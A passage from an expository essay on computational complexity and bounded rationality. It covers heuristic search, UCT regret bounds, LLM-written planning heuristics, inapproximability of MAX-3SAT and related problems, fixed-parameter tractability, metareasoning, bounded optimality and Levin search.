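| 1 | 76,599 | 19,800 | 881 |
| The tile's number | 482,948 | 94,301 | 36,932 |
| The square of its number | Unsolved after 3,575,939 | 1,699,265 | 1,156,044 |

In the first row, greedy search is 87 times as fast as A* but finds a solution of 168 moves instead of 28. Its advantage shrinks in the other rows because the 14 and the 15 have to swap, which requires one of them to first move away from its goal. The heuristic adds up how far each tile is from its place, so this move raises the estimate by at least 14 in the second row and at least 196 in the third. Greedy search therefore first tries a vast number of rearrangements of the low-numbered tiles, which raise the estimate less.

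Accepting any plan, rather than requiring an optimal one, saves much work when the heuristic's estimate leads steadily towards a goal, but much less when it has deep traps. Traps of some kind are unavoidable in general, because even deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Game programs such as AlphaGo, which plays Go, use *Monte Carlo tree search*. A basic version called UCT follows one path after another from the current position and records the rewards. At each node, it takes the branch with the highest score, which is the branch's average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for branches it has rarely tried.

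Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, showed that a search guided by the rewards it has found so far can go badly wrong. Their example is a chain of *D* decisions to stop or continue. With *D* = 10, stopping at the first decision earns 0.9, stopping at the second earns 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the tenth, but continuing all ten times earns 1. Until the search reaches the end of the chain, the rewards it finds favor stopping earlier.

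Out of *n* tries, UCT takes a branch that looks worse only about log *n* times, so it reaches the second decision about log *n* times, the third about log log *n* times, and so on. For UCT to reach the end of the chain, *n* has to be roughly a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^...)), whose height grows with *D*. Coquelin and Munos prove a lower bound of this form on the reward UCT can lose in the worst case.

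*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) fixes an oversight in the original proofs and extends the analysis to AlphaGo and its successors. These programs try the worse-looking branch more often, about √*n* times, which lowers the bound to nearly 2^(2^D). For *D* = 10, 2^(2^D) has 309 digits.

The chain has only eleven possible outcomes, however, so a program that tried each one once would find the best within eleven tries. Orseau and Munos note that their bounds don't apply to a search that never revisits a finished outcome. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) objects instead that such worst cases don't explain why UCT plays Go well with the limited number of tries it has during a game. The bounds describe what a particular search rule does on a misleading tree, but they don't show that the tree is hard to search or that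 real games resemble it.

### Heuristics written by language models

People used to write the best heuristics by hand for each domain, or have a program learn them from solved examples. Language models can now write them as code. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave a model the description of a planning domain and asked it 25 times for a heuristic in Python. They kept the one that solved the most training tasks and used it in greedy search on new, mostly larger tasks. In Blocksworld, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488.

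A planner using heuristics written by the model DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 test tasks. The same planner solved 243 with a standard general-purpose heuristic. A much faster planner solved 324 with the best traditional heuristic, and a leading method for learning heuristics from examples solved 371. An error in the model's code can slow the search or prevent it from finishing, but it can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner itself applies the actions.

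*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) later extended this approach to a planner that breaks large tasks into smaller ones. The planner solved 143 of 180 problems with machine-written heuristics, compared with 132 with the better of two standard heuristics.

These heuristics may overestimate, so A* cannot guarantee a shortest plan with them. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, write each heuristic together with a proof that it is admissible. The proof is written in Lean, a language for programs and proofs, and a small program called Lean's kernel checks it. In their version of Miconic, for example, the heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger, one for each passenger in the lift, and one for each floor besides its current one that the lift still has to visit. No action can lower this sum by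 more than 1, and the sum is 0 at the goal, so it never exceeds the number of actions left.

The model produced an accepted heuristic and proof for each of the 13 domains that Pereira and colleagues tried. With these heuristics, A* found shortest plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. In three new domains that the model could not have seen in public training data, A* solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51. Much of the gain on the competition tasks comes from one domain, Spanner, in which a worker walks one way down a corridor and must collect enough spanners on the way. The heuristic detects when too few are left. Without Spanner, A* solved 209 competition tasks and Scorpion solved 191.

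The two projects used the same test tasks in eight domains, so we can roughly compare finding any plan with finding a shortest one.

| Domain (90 tasks each) | Any plan (Corrêa and colleagues) | Shortest plan (Pereira and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 66 | 20 |
| Childsnack | 22 | 16 |
| Floortile | 4 | 20 |
| Miconic | 90 | 37 |
| Rovers | 32 | 18 |
| Sokoban | 30 | 30 |
| Spanner | 70 | 72 |
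| Transport | 59 | 14 |
| Total | 373 | 227 |

Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per task and Pereira and colleagues only 5, which favours the first column, but the results in the second column come from a newer model and a faster planner. The large gaps in Blocksworld and Miconic fit Helmert and Röger's analysis, because A* with an admissible heuristic must still examine every state whose total is below the optimal cost. The gap is reversed in Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles and can trap themselves behind wet paint. A greedy search with a poor estimate probably spends most of its time in such dead ends.

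Large tasks remain hard to solve optimally even with the new heuristics. Of the 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, Pereira and colleagues solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13.

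## Does settling for a good-enough answer remove the difficulty?

When an exact answer takes too much computation, the usual advice is to use a fast heuristic that gets most cases right or comes close. If P differs from NP, a polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem must sometimes miss the exact answer. It may still guarantee something useful, depending on the problem and on what counts as good enough.

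### The heuristic computes something else

Paul Thagard's theory of coherence describes how people decide what to believe. A person has a network of statements, some of which fit together and some of which conflict. The person should accept both or neither of two statements that fit together, and exactly one of two that conflict. According to the theory, people choose which statements to accept and reject so as to satisfy as many of these constraints as possible. That task is NP-hard, and Thagard has argued that such tasks require approximate methods.

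Suppose four statements form a ring, and each conflicts with its two neighbours. Accepting statements 1 and 3 and rejecting 2 and 4 satisfies all four constraints. Suppose a heuristic starts by accepting the first half of the statements, then changes one verdict at a time as long as each change increases the number of satisfied constraints. It starts by accepting 1 and 2, which satisfies two constraints. Changing any single verdict satisfies one more constraint but breaks another, so the heuristic stops.

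Let *f* be the function that maps each network to its best verdicts, and *f*_H the function that maps it to the heuristic's verdicts. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010) argues that the heuristic can't explain how people compute *f*, because it doesn't compute *f*. A psychologist who claims that people compute *f* by running this heuristic makes contradictory predictions about the ring. The paper proposes revising the theory, either by replacing *f* with *f*_H, which the heuristic computes exactly, or by finding another tractable function that fits what people do.

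The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford defend intractable theories by arguing that people only behave *as if* they calculated the best response, just as a bird flies without knowing aerodynamics. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) reply in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* that NP-hardness is a property of the relation between inputs and outputs, so it applies whether the process is conscious, symbolic or neural. They find it implausible that evolution or learning worked out the answers in advance for abilities that have to deal with an unlimited variety of new inputs. They do accept one reading of "as if", in which people compute a tractable function that matches the intractable one on the inputs of normal life but may differ from it elsewhere.

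An agent that runs a heuristic has therefore solved an easier problem instead of the original hard one. The practical question is how closely its answers can match the answers to the original problem.

### Limits on how close a heuristic can come

van Rooij and colleagues prove three lemmas about this, all on the assumption that P differs from NP. One is that a polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem can't be wrong on only finitely many inputs. If it were, a programmer could store the right answers to those inputs in a table and have the program check the table before running the heuristic. The table has a fixed size, so the corrected program would still run in polynomial time, and it would be right on every input.

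Another lemma concerns the distance between the heuristic's answer and the correct one. Suppose a heuristic for the coherence problem always gave verdicts that differed from the best ones on at most three statements. With 100 statements, only 166,751 sets of verdicts are that close to the heuristic's answer, so a program could count the constraints each set satisfies and keep the best. The number of sets grows as the cube of the number of statements, so this would solve the problem exactly in polynomial time. The same argument works for any constant distance, and for any NP-hard problem in which a program can quickly list the nearby answers and recognise the right one among them.

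The number of verdicts that differ from a best answer is a poor measure of how much worse an answer is. If we reverse every verdict in a best answer, all 100 verdicts differ, but the same constraints hold, because each constraint depends only on whether two verdicts match. A simple heuristic guarantees at least half the best achievable value. It goes through the statements in order and gives each one the verdict that satisfies more of its constraints with earlier statements. Each step satisfies at least half of the constraints it settles, so the final answer satisfies at least half of all the constraints.

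A heuristic can't guarantee an answer within a fixed *number* of constraints of the best one. If it always came within five, we could give it six separate copies of a network as a single large network. It would fall short by at most five constraints in total, so it would solve at least one copy perfectly. Van Rooij and colleagues (2014) call a problem self-paddable if several instances can be combined into one this way, and note that many theories of cognition seem to have this property.

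The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer holds that people have a toolbox of simple heuristics, each suited to different environments. Suppose that, for every input to an NP-hard problem, at least one heuristic in a fixed toolbox gives the right answer in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time procedure can always pick out that answer, because running all the heuristics and picking the right output would solve the problem in polynomial time.

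For SAT, a toolbox of two heuristics, "always answer yes" and "always answer no", contains the right answer for every formula, so the only difficulty is choosing between them. In the coherence problem, a program can choose easily by counting the constraints that each answer satisfies. The lemma then implies that no fixed toolbox of fast heuristics produces a best answer for every network.

### Slightly better than a coin flip

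van Rooij and colleagues also criticise the view, which they attribute to Gigerenzer and the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, that a problem becomes tractable once an agent only has to beat random guessing or do well enough. They give two counterexamples based on SAT. The first, "guess-SAT", requires a yes-or-no answer that is right with probability greater than one half. They state that it is intractable if P differs from NP and if fast programs gain no essential power from flipping coins.

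As they define it, though, guess-SAT is easy. A program can pick one assignment at random and answer "yes" if it makes the formula true. Otherwise it answers "yes" with a probability just below one half. For a formula with three variables, let this probability be 15/32:

- If the formula is unsatisfiable, like the five-clause example at the start, the program correctly answers "no" with probability 17/32, or about 53.1%.
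- If the formula is satisfiable, at least one of the eight assignments works, so the program correctly answers "yes" with probability at least 1/8 + 7/8 × 15/32, or about 53.5%.

For *n* variables, the program uses ½ − 2^−(*n*+2) in place of 15/32, and it is still right with probability above one half on every formula. Problems that allow such a program make up the complexity class PP, which includes SAT.

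The guarantee is useless in practice. With 100 variables, the program's advantage over a coin flip is about 2 × 10⁻³¹. A majority vote over many runs would make the program reliable, but the number of runs needed is roughly one over the square of the advantage, or about 10⁶¹.

The claim is correct if the advantage must stay above some fixed amount. If a fast program were right about every formula with probability at least two-thirds, a majority vote over 300 runs would be wrong less than one time in a million. Every problem in NP would then have a fast, reliable program, which most researchers think is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues (2014) avoid the error by requiring a *high* probability of the right answer.

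### How many clauses are enough?

The other counterexample is "good-enough-SAT", in which the agent sets a number of clauses as its aspiration level and has to find an assignment that makes that many true. This is NP-hard in general, because the agent might require all the clauses to be true, but it is not NP-hard for every aspiration level.

In some formulas, every clause contains three different variables, each plain or negated. Only one of the eight combinations of values makes such a clause false, so a random assignment makes it true with probability 7/8. With 800 clauses, a random assignment makes 700 true on average.

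A program can guarantee this number without luck by fixing the variables one at a time. Suppose x₁ appears plain in 30 clauses and negated in 20. Making x₁ true raises the chance that each of the 30 clauses is true from 7/8 to 1, and lowers the chance for each of the 20 from 7/8 to 3/4. The expected number of true clauses rises by 30/8 − 20/8 = 1.25, and making x₁ false would lower it by the same amount. At every step, at least one of the two values doesn't lower the expected number, and the program chooses that value. Once all the variables are fixed, the expected number is the actual number, so at least 700 clauses are true.

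In the problem MAX-3SAT, the task is to satisfy as many as possible of a set of logical clauses, each containing at most three variables. *Some optimal inapproximability results* (Håstad, 2001) proves that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction above 7/8 of the maximum number of satisfiable clauses, not even 88%.

To prove that even a good-enough answer is hard to find, Håstad needed a reduction that leaves a wide gap between the best results for "yes" and "no" instances. An ordinary reduction wouldn't be enough. Trevisan (2004), in *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, points out that the formulas produced by the standard proof of Cook's theorem always have an easily found assignment that makes all but one clause true, so an agent willing to miss one clause would have no trouble with them.

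His translation uses *probabilistically checkable proofs*. Someone who claims that the answer to a question in NP is "yes" writes down evidence as a long string of bits. A checker picks three bits by a random rule and tests whether their sum is odd or even, whichever the rule requires. If the answer is "yes", some string passes nearly all the possible tests, but if it is "no", every string fails almost half of them.

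Each test is an equation in three variables that four clauses can express. For example, "x + y + z is odd" rules out four of the eight combinations of values, and each clause rules out one of those four. If the equation holds, all four clauses are true, and if it fails, exactly three are. With 1,000 equations and so 4,000 clauses, nearly all the clauses can be true at once in a "yes" instance, but in a "no" instance at best about half the equations hold, which gives about 500 × 4 + 500 × 3 = 3,500 true clauses, or 7/8 of the total. An algorithm that always satisfied at least 88% of the maximum possible number of clauses would satisfy more than 3,500 in every "yes" instance, and so would tell the two cases apart.

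The difficulty therefore remains even when almost every clause could be true and the satisficer wants only slightly more true clauses than chance would provide. *P-Optimal Algorithms Revisited* recounts a weaker result from 1981, in which Lieberherr and Specker proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the fraction of clauses that can be true exceeds 7/8 by a fixed amount.

### From any accuracy to none

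The knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit is NP-hard to solve exactly, but an agent can get as close to the best value as it likes. Suppose there are 100 items, each light enough to take alone, and the most valuable is worth €10,000. To lose at most 1%, the agent rounds every value down to a multiple of €1. Rounding lowers each item's value by less than €1, so the total loss is less than €100, which is within 1% because the best set is worth at least €10,000. In general, the agent rounds down to a multiple of the tolerated fraction times the top value, divided by the number of items.

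The rounded values of the 100 items are whole numbers up to 10,000, so no set of items has a total value above 1 million. The agent goes through the items one by one, keeping a table of the lightest set found so far for each possible total. This takes about 100 × 1 million = 100 million steps, whereas trying every set would mean checking more than 10³⁰ of them. Halving the permitted loss only doubles the number of steps.

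The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. If the distances can be any numbers, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a tour at most a million times as long as the shortest, unless P equals NP. Suppose only some pairs of cities are joined by a direct road. Deciding whether a tour can use only these roads is NP-complete. Give each existing road length 0 and each missing one length 1. If a suitable tour exists, the shortest length is 0, and a million times 0 is still 0, so the method would have to return a tour that uses only existing roads.

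The traveling salesman problem becomes easier to approximate when the distances between cities resemble real ones. If going through a third city is never shorter than going directly, Christofides's 1976 method guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. If the cities are points on a flat map, polynomial-time methods can come within any chosen percentage of the shortest length.

The way we measure loss can matter just as much. Suppose a party host has 1,000 possible guests and a list of pairs who can't be in the same room. Inviting as many people as possible is the same as leaving out as few as possible. The host can repeatedly pick a listed pair who are both still invited and drop both. Any solution has to drop at least one person from each of these pairs, so this method drops at most twice as many people as necessary. But if the best plan drops 490 and invites 510, the host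 might drop 980 and invite only 20.

The table lists these guarantees and limits that Trevisan reports. "Fast" means in polynomial time, and the last column assumes that P differs from NP.

| Problem | What a fast method can guarantee | What no fast method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | Any chosen percentage below 100% of the best value | The best value |
| Travelling salesman on a flat map | Within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour | The shortest tour |
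| Travelling salesman, direct route never longer | At most 1.5 times the shortest tour | Less than 220/219 times the shortest tour |
| Clauses with three variables | 7/8 of the best number | Any fixed fraction above 7/8 |
| Dropping the fewest guests | At most twice the fewest | Less than about 1.36 times the fewest |
| Inviting the most guests | No fixed fraction of the most | Any fixed fraction of the most |
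| Travelling salesman, any distances | No fixed multiple of the shortest tour | Any fixed multiple of the shortest tour |

The knapsack problem is a counterexample to van Rooij and colleagues' general claim that a fast procedure can approximate a theory's function only if the function is itself tractable. They draw this claim from their lemma about distance, which supports it for distance but not for value. They are more careful in their 2014 paper, where they distinguish between closeness in value, in the structure of the answer and in the probability of being right, and describe intractable functions with good fast approximations as exceptions.

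### Making the inputs easier

Lowering the standard is only one way to make a problem tractable, and it doesn't always work. If every clause of a SAT formula has at most two variables, a program can decide in polynomial time whether all the clauses can be true together, by chaining "if ... then" statements as we did with the short clauses of the five-clause formula. But finding the largest number of clauses that can be true together is still NP-hard for these formulas. So requiring perfection is neither necessary nor sufficient for intractability, as van Rooij and colleagues point out.

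van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science’s blessing*, notes that if a function is tractable, it stays tractable when we restrict it to fewer inputs, and if it is intractable, it stays intractable when we extend it to more. An intractable theory of some ability may therefore be right about every input people actually meet and merely cover too many others. In the bird analogy, flight might be intractable in a storm with arbitrarily complex winds, but birds only need to fly in normal weather.

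This argument needs a description of the normal inputs and a proof that they are easier. Parameterized complexity, a branch of complexity theory, provides tools for such proofs. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in at most *g*(*k*) × *n*^*c* steps, where *n* is the size of the input, *k* is some other feature of it, and *c* is a constant. The function *g* may grow exponentially or faster, but it depends only on *k*, so large inputs are manageable as long as *k* is small.

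Suppose the party host wants to know whether dropping ten people is enough to remove every conflict. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten people out of 1,000. But at least one person in each conflicting pair has to go, so the host can pick any such pair, try dropping each of the two, and repeat with another remaining pair. After ten drops, this gives at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With 10,000 possible guests, there would still be at most 1,024, although checking each would take longer.

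The host can also shrink the problem before starting. The host must drop anyone with more than ten conflicts, because keeping them would mean dropping more than ten others. Nobody left then has more than ten conflicts, so dropping ten people can resolve at most 100. If more than 100 conflicts remain, the answer is no. Otherwise, the difficult part of the problem has at most 100 conflicts, however long the guest list was. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) describes searching for such small "kernels" as one practical way to deal with NP-hard problems.

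Fixed-parameter tractability helps only if the parameter is small in the inputs that matter. van Rooij and colleagues mention that good-enough-SAT with two variables per clause is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the aspiration level, the number of clauses the agent requires to be satisfied. Part of the reason is simple. If the agent requires at most half the clauses, either the all-true or the all-false assignment will satisfy enough of them, as it did for Camara's investor. If it requires six clauses and that is more than half, the formula has fewer than twelve clauses and so fewer than 24 variables, and the agent can try every assignment. But an agent that wants to satisfy 95% of a million clauses has an aspiration level of 950,000, which is too large for this result to help.

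### When the hardness carries over

An agent that decides by heuristics still faces a problem's difficulty if it must guarantee a standard on every instance and that standard is itself hard to guarantee. This is true whatever method the agent uses, because the theorems cover every algorithm. For example, an agent faces an NP-hard task if, for any formula, it must satisfy at least 88% of the largest number of clauses that can be true at once, but not if it must satisfy only 7/8 (87.5%) of that number.

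These theorems do not apply to an agent that guarantees nothing about individual instances. It can use a heuristic that sometimes fails, and complexity theory then limits only how rare the failures can be. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012) explain in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* that if a polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard yes-or-no problem were wrong on at most, say, *n*² of the inputs of each length *n*, then P would equal NP. The same holds for a heuristic that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes returns "don't know", if those outputs count as failures.

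Such limits still allow a tiny failure rate, since there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. Hemaspaandra and Williams describe a trick that makes this rate almost meaningless. The trick works on any NP-complete problem. It adds a long row of 1s to each question, so that a 10-bit question becomes a 112-bit one, and makes "no" the correct answer for any string without the right padding. At most 1,024 of the 5 × 10³³ strings of 112 bits are properly padded questions, so a program that always answers "no" is right about nearly all strings of this length. Yet the padded problem is still NP-complete, and the program is useless to anyone who asks only properly padded questions.

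A failure rate is therefore informative only if we know which instances the agent will meet. *Average-Case Complexity* accordingly defines a heuristic algorithm as one with a maximum probability of error on inputs drawn from a given distribution. NP-hardness alone doesn't determine whether a good heuristic exists in this sense, but even typical inputs may be hard under some distributions. Uriel Feige, for instance, explored the assumption that no fast program can identify most large random formulas with many three-variable clauses as unsatisfiable without ever mislabelling a satisfiable one. The assumption is unproven, but Trevisan reports that it would rule out good approximations for the problem of splitting a network into equal halves with as few links as possible between them.

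## Can an agent work out how much to think?

An agent may have a fast heuristic that often fails and a slower method that fails less often. It has to choose which one to run and for how long, and choosing well also takes computing time. A chess player with ten minutes left could spend one of them deciding which moves to analyse, but working out whether one minute is the right amount would use up more of the ten. Computer scientists call reasoning about one's own reasoning *metareasoning*.

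*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes deciding how much to think as an infinite regress of problems, each taking more computation than the last. It considers an agent in a Markov decision process that can either act now or improve its plan first. The time needed to choose optimally between the two is at most polynomial in the planner's running time, so the choice counts as tractable. In practice it still takes appreciably longer than planning, and an agent with too little time to finish its plan has no time for a harder problem. The agent would also have to know how its plan will change as it keeps planning. It could find out by running the planner to the end, but then it would no longer need to decide whether to keep planning.

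### Scheduling one's own thinking

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that three simple versions of deciding how much to think are NP-hard. In one, an agent divides its time among several tasks. Their example is a newspaper company that receives its orders by midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. A program can improve each city's routes, and the company knows exactly how much money each extra hour of running it would save. With five hours, the best schedule spends three on the first city and two on the second, and saves 2.5 units of money. If the company had six hours, the best schedule would spend all six on the third city and save 4.

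To prove that such scheduling is hard, Conitzer and Sandholm translated the knapsack problem into it. An item that weighs *c* and is worth *v* becomes a task that saves nothing for the first *c* minutes, then €1 a minute for *v* minutes, and nothing after that. An agent with C + V minutes can save €V only if it spends at most C minutes on the initial periods that save nothing. It can do this exactly when some set of items weighs at most C and is worth at least V.

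The result is weaker than it sounds because it depends on enormous time budgets. A scheduler that works in whole minutes can use the table method for the knapsack problem, recording the best total saving for each number of minutes. For 100 tasks and 300 minutes, this takes about 4.5 million steps, which a computer finishes in well under a second. If every task has diminishing returns from the start, the scheduler can skip the table and give each minute to the task where it saves the most. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that many programs don't have diminishing returns from the start, because they need a set-up phase before they improve anything.

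Choosing how much to think is harder when the agent is uncertain what thinking will reveal. In the second example, a robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all.

| Option | Chance of finding metal | Value if found | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig for gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Dig for silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Dig for copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't dig | – | 1 (certain) | – |

The silver and copper tests are always right, and the gold test is right 14 times out of 15. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, only gold could be better, so it should test for gold next. If it doesn't, it should test for copper. This plan is worth about 2.28 on average, compared with 1.5 for digging at the silver site without testing. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding which option to examine first is NP-hard even if each option allows only one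 test with two possible results and turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

The third problem is to choose questions that identify the state of the world, as when a robot at the edge of a gap must find out whether it faces a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If the state determines every answer, the problem is NP-hard, because the agent may need the smallest set of questions that rules out every state but one. If some answers are random, it is PSPACE-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm proved PSPACE-hardness by translating into this problem the version of SAT in which the player's moves alternate with coin flips.

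They don't regard their results as an argument against metareasoning, because the theorems concern the *best* use of thinking time and an agent can settle for one that is merely good.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed ending the regress by changing what we optimise. No real chess program can act like the ideal agent at every moment, because finding the best move takes time, and a program that eventually finds it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Looking for the best sequence of computations before each move doesn't help, because finding that sequence is often harder than finding the move.

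Russell and Subramanian instead ask which program the agent should run. Let V(*l*, M, E) be the expected value of the outcome when machine M runs program *l* in a set of environments E, each with a given probability. A program is *bounded optimal* if it has the highest V(*l*, M, E) of all the programs M can run.

Such a program always exists if M has a fixed amount of memory. A computer with 8 megabytes can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score in chess tournaments. The regress ends because V counts time spent on every kind of thinking. The best program spends a second planning its thinking before each move only if doing so raises its expected score. Otherwise it starts analysing immediately.

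### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best programs for a simulated machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine has several neural networks to choose from, and slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine must act on the answer of the best network that has finished.

If the arrival time of the next letter is known, the machine should run only the most accurate network that can finish in time. If it is unknown, the machine may sort more letters correctly by running a quick network first and a slower one afterwards. Suppose network A takes 2 seconds and is right 30% of the time, network B takes 5 seconds and is right 50% of the time, and the next letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. B alone finishes in time with probability ½, so the machine sorts 25% of the letters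 correctly. If the machine runs A and then B, A finishes after 2 seconds and B after 7. The machine then uses A's answer 50% of the time and B's answer 30% of the time, so it sorts 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 30% of the letters correctly.

The simulation used 40 networks, with running times from 1 to 40. The best sequence always orders its networks from least to most accurate. That leaves 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, but an algorithm that fills in a table finds the best one in roughly a million steps. At six letters a minute, the rate that suited the machine best, the best sequence earned about 7% more than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the letters arrived less regularly.

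### Doubling the time limit

The designer of the mail sorter knew how likely the next letter was to arrive at each moment. Russell and Subramanian also describe a program that does not require this knowledge. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer so far.

Suppose the deadline turns out to be 100 seconds. The first time limit that covers it is 128 seconds, and running everything up to and including that limit takes 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 128 = 255 seconds. A machine four times as fast finishes in about 64 seconds, so by the deadline it has an answer at least as good as the best program on the original machine could give. The same is true of any deadline, because the first sufficient limit is always less than twice the deadline, and all the limits up to it add up to less than four times the deadline.

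Russell and Subramanian call a program *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there is a constant *k* such that, in every sufficiently complex environment, the program running on a machine *k* times as fast does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. They compare programs by their worst results in environments of each complexity. The doubling program meets this standard whatever the deadline, provided its parts do.

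The program still needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, it can stop then. If there is no deadline but time costs money, someone has to set an aspiration level, and the program stops at the first answer that meets it. This is Simon's satisficing, and it is part of an optimal design only if the designer can work out the right level.

### Who finds the program?

In all these examples, the designer solves the hard problem before the agent starts work. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes bounded optimality as moving the problem from the agent to its designer. This helps if the designer has more time or if the agent will use the program on millions of letters. But the definition doesn't include a method for finding the program, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for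 richer classes of programs than their sequences of networks.

In the 1970s, Leonid Levin described a way to automate the search. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains it with two algorithms. If we don't know which will solve a problem faster, we can run both in parallel at half speed, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. *Levin search* runs all programs in parallel, giving a program of *l* bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. It checks every output and stops at the first correct one, so it works only for problems whose solutions are quick to check.

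According to Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), if a program of *l* bits solves an instance, Levin search solves it in at most 2ˡ times the time needed to run that program and check its answer. The factor 2ˡ is the same for instances of any size, so Levin search is optimal up to a constant factor.

If P equals NP, some program finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable SAT instance in polynomial time. Levin search would run this program along with all the others, so it would also find the assignments in polynomial time, even if nobody ever identified the program.

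The constant factor makes Levin search useless in practice. For a program of 50 bits, the constant is 2⁵⁰, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. Suppose such a program could find and check an assignment for *n* variables in *n*² steps. Levin search might then need 10¹⁹ steps for 100 variables, which would take about 360 years at a billion steps a second. For 50 variables, it might need 2,500 times as many steps as a truth table has rows. Fifty bits is also very short for a useful program, and each additional bit doubles the constant.

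Hutter designed an algorithm that replaces this factor with 5. It searches for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, and runs the program with the shortest proven time limit. The search for proofs adds a fixed number of steps, which for a proof of only 1,000 bits is more than 10³⁰⁰. AIXItl also begins by searching through proofs and has a similar drawback. Hutter warns that the usual notation for running times can be "severely misleading", because it leaves out constants, even one as large as 10⁴².

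Prior knowledge can make the constant smaller. Hutter reports that Jürgen Schmidhuber developed the first practical variants of Levin search, partly by choosing the programming language carefully and reusing pieces of earlier solutions. Someone who chooses a language suited to the problem does part of the search in advance. If the right program takes 20 bits in that language instead of 50, the constant falls to about a million.

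### Charging for computation

Economists can also model thinking as something that lowers an agent's utility. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes an agent that chooses a Turing machine, and its utility depends on both the machine's output and a measure of complexity, such as running time. In one example, the agent wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for saying "pass". If computing lowers utility enough, the best machine may try a quick test and pass when the result is inconclusive.

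The standard theory can't describe this agent, because it assumes that the agent already knows every mathematical fact. An agent that knew whether the number was prime would choose a machine that simply prints the right answer. Halpern and colleagues therefore let the agent give some probability to "impossible" states, such as one in which 91 is prime or a slow machine finishes early.

Their model can explain some apparently irrational behaviour. Suppose an agent earns €1 for guessing a hidden bit, each signal about the bit is right 75% of the time, and reading a signal costs 5 cents. After three signals that agree, the agent is 96.4% sure. Complete certainty would add only 3.6 cents to its expected earnings, which is less than the cost of reading another signal, so it should ignore all later signals, even if a hundred of them point the other way. Psychologists who observed this would say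 the agent gives too much weight to first impressions.

The model can also assign a value to information that only saves computation. For example, learning the first 20 digits of a safe's 40-digit binary combination reduces the combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, even though it gives the agent no information about what is inside.

Counting computation against the agent's utility doesn't end the regress. The agent still has to find the machine with the highest expected utility, and the model leaves out the difficulty of this search unless the complexity measure includes it.

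### Testing promises

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory can determine how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing on any given problem. They instead consider an agent that faces an endless series of choices and has to learn which methods to trust.

In every round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward each round. For example, the list may contain every program that runs within a certain time limit. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

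- *No overestimation.* In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. In these tests, the total of the rewards minus the promises must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

The agent may therefore turn down a tempting promise forever only if the hypothesis has a bad record of keeping its promises.

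Suppose that in round *t* the agent can either accept a sure payment *x*ₜ or be paid the value of the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. The agent soon becomes unable to calculate these digits in time. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that it then can't predict them better than a coin flip, which seems true but hasn't been proved.

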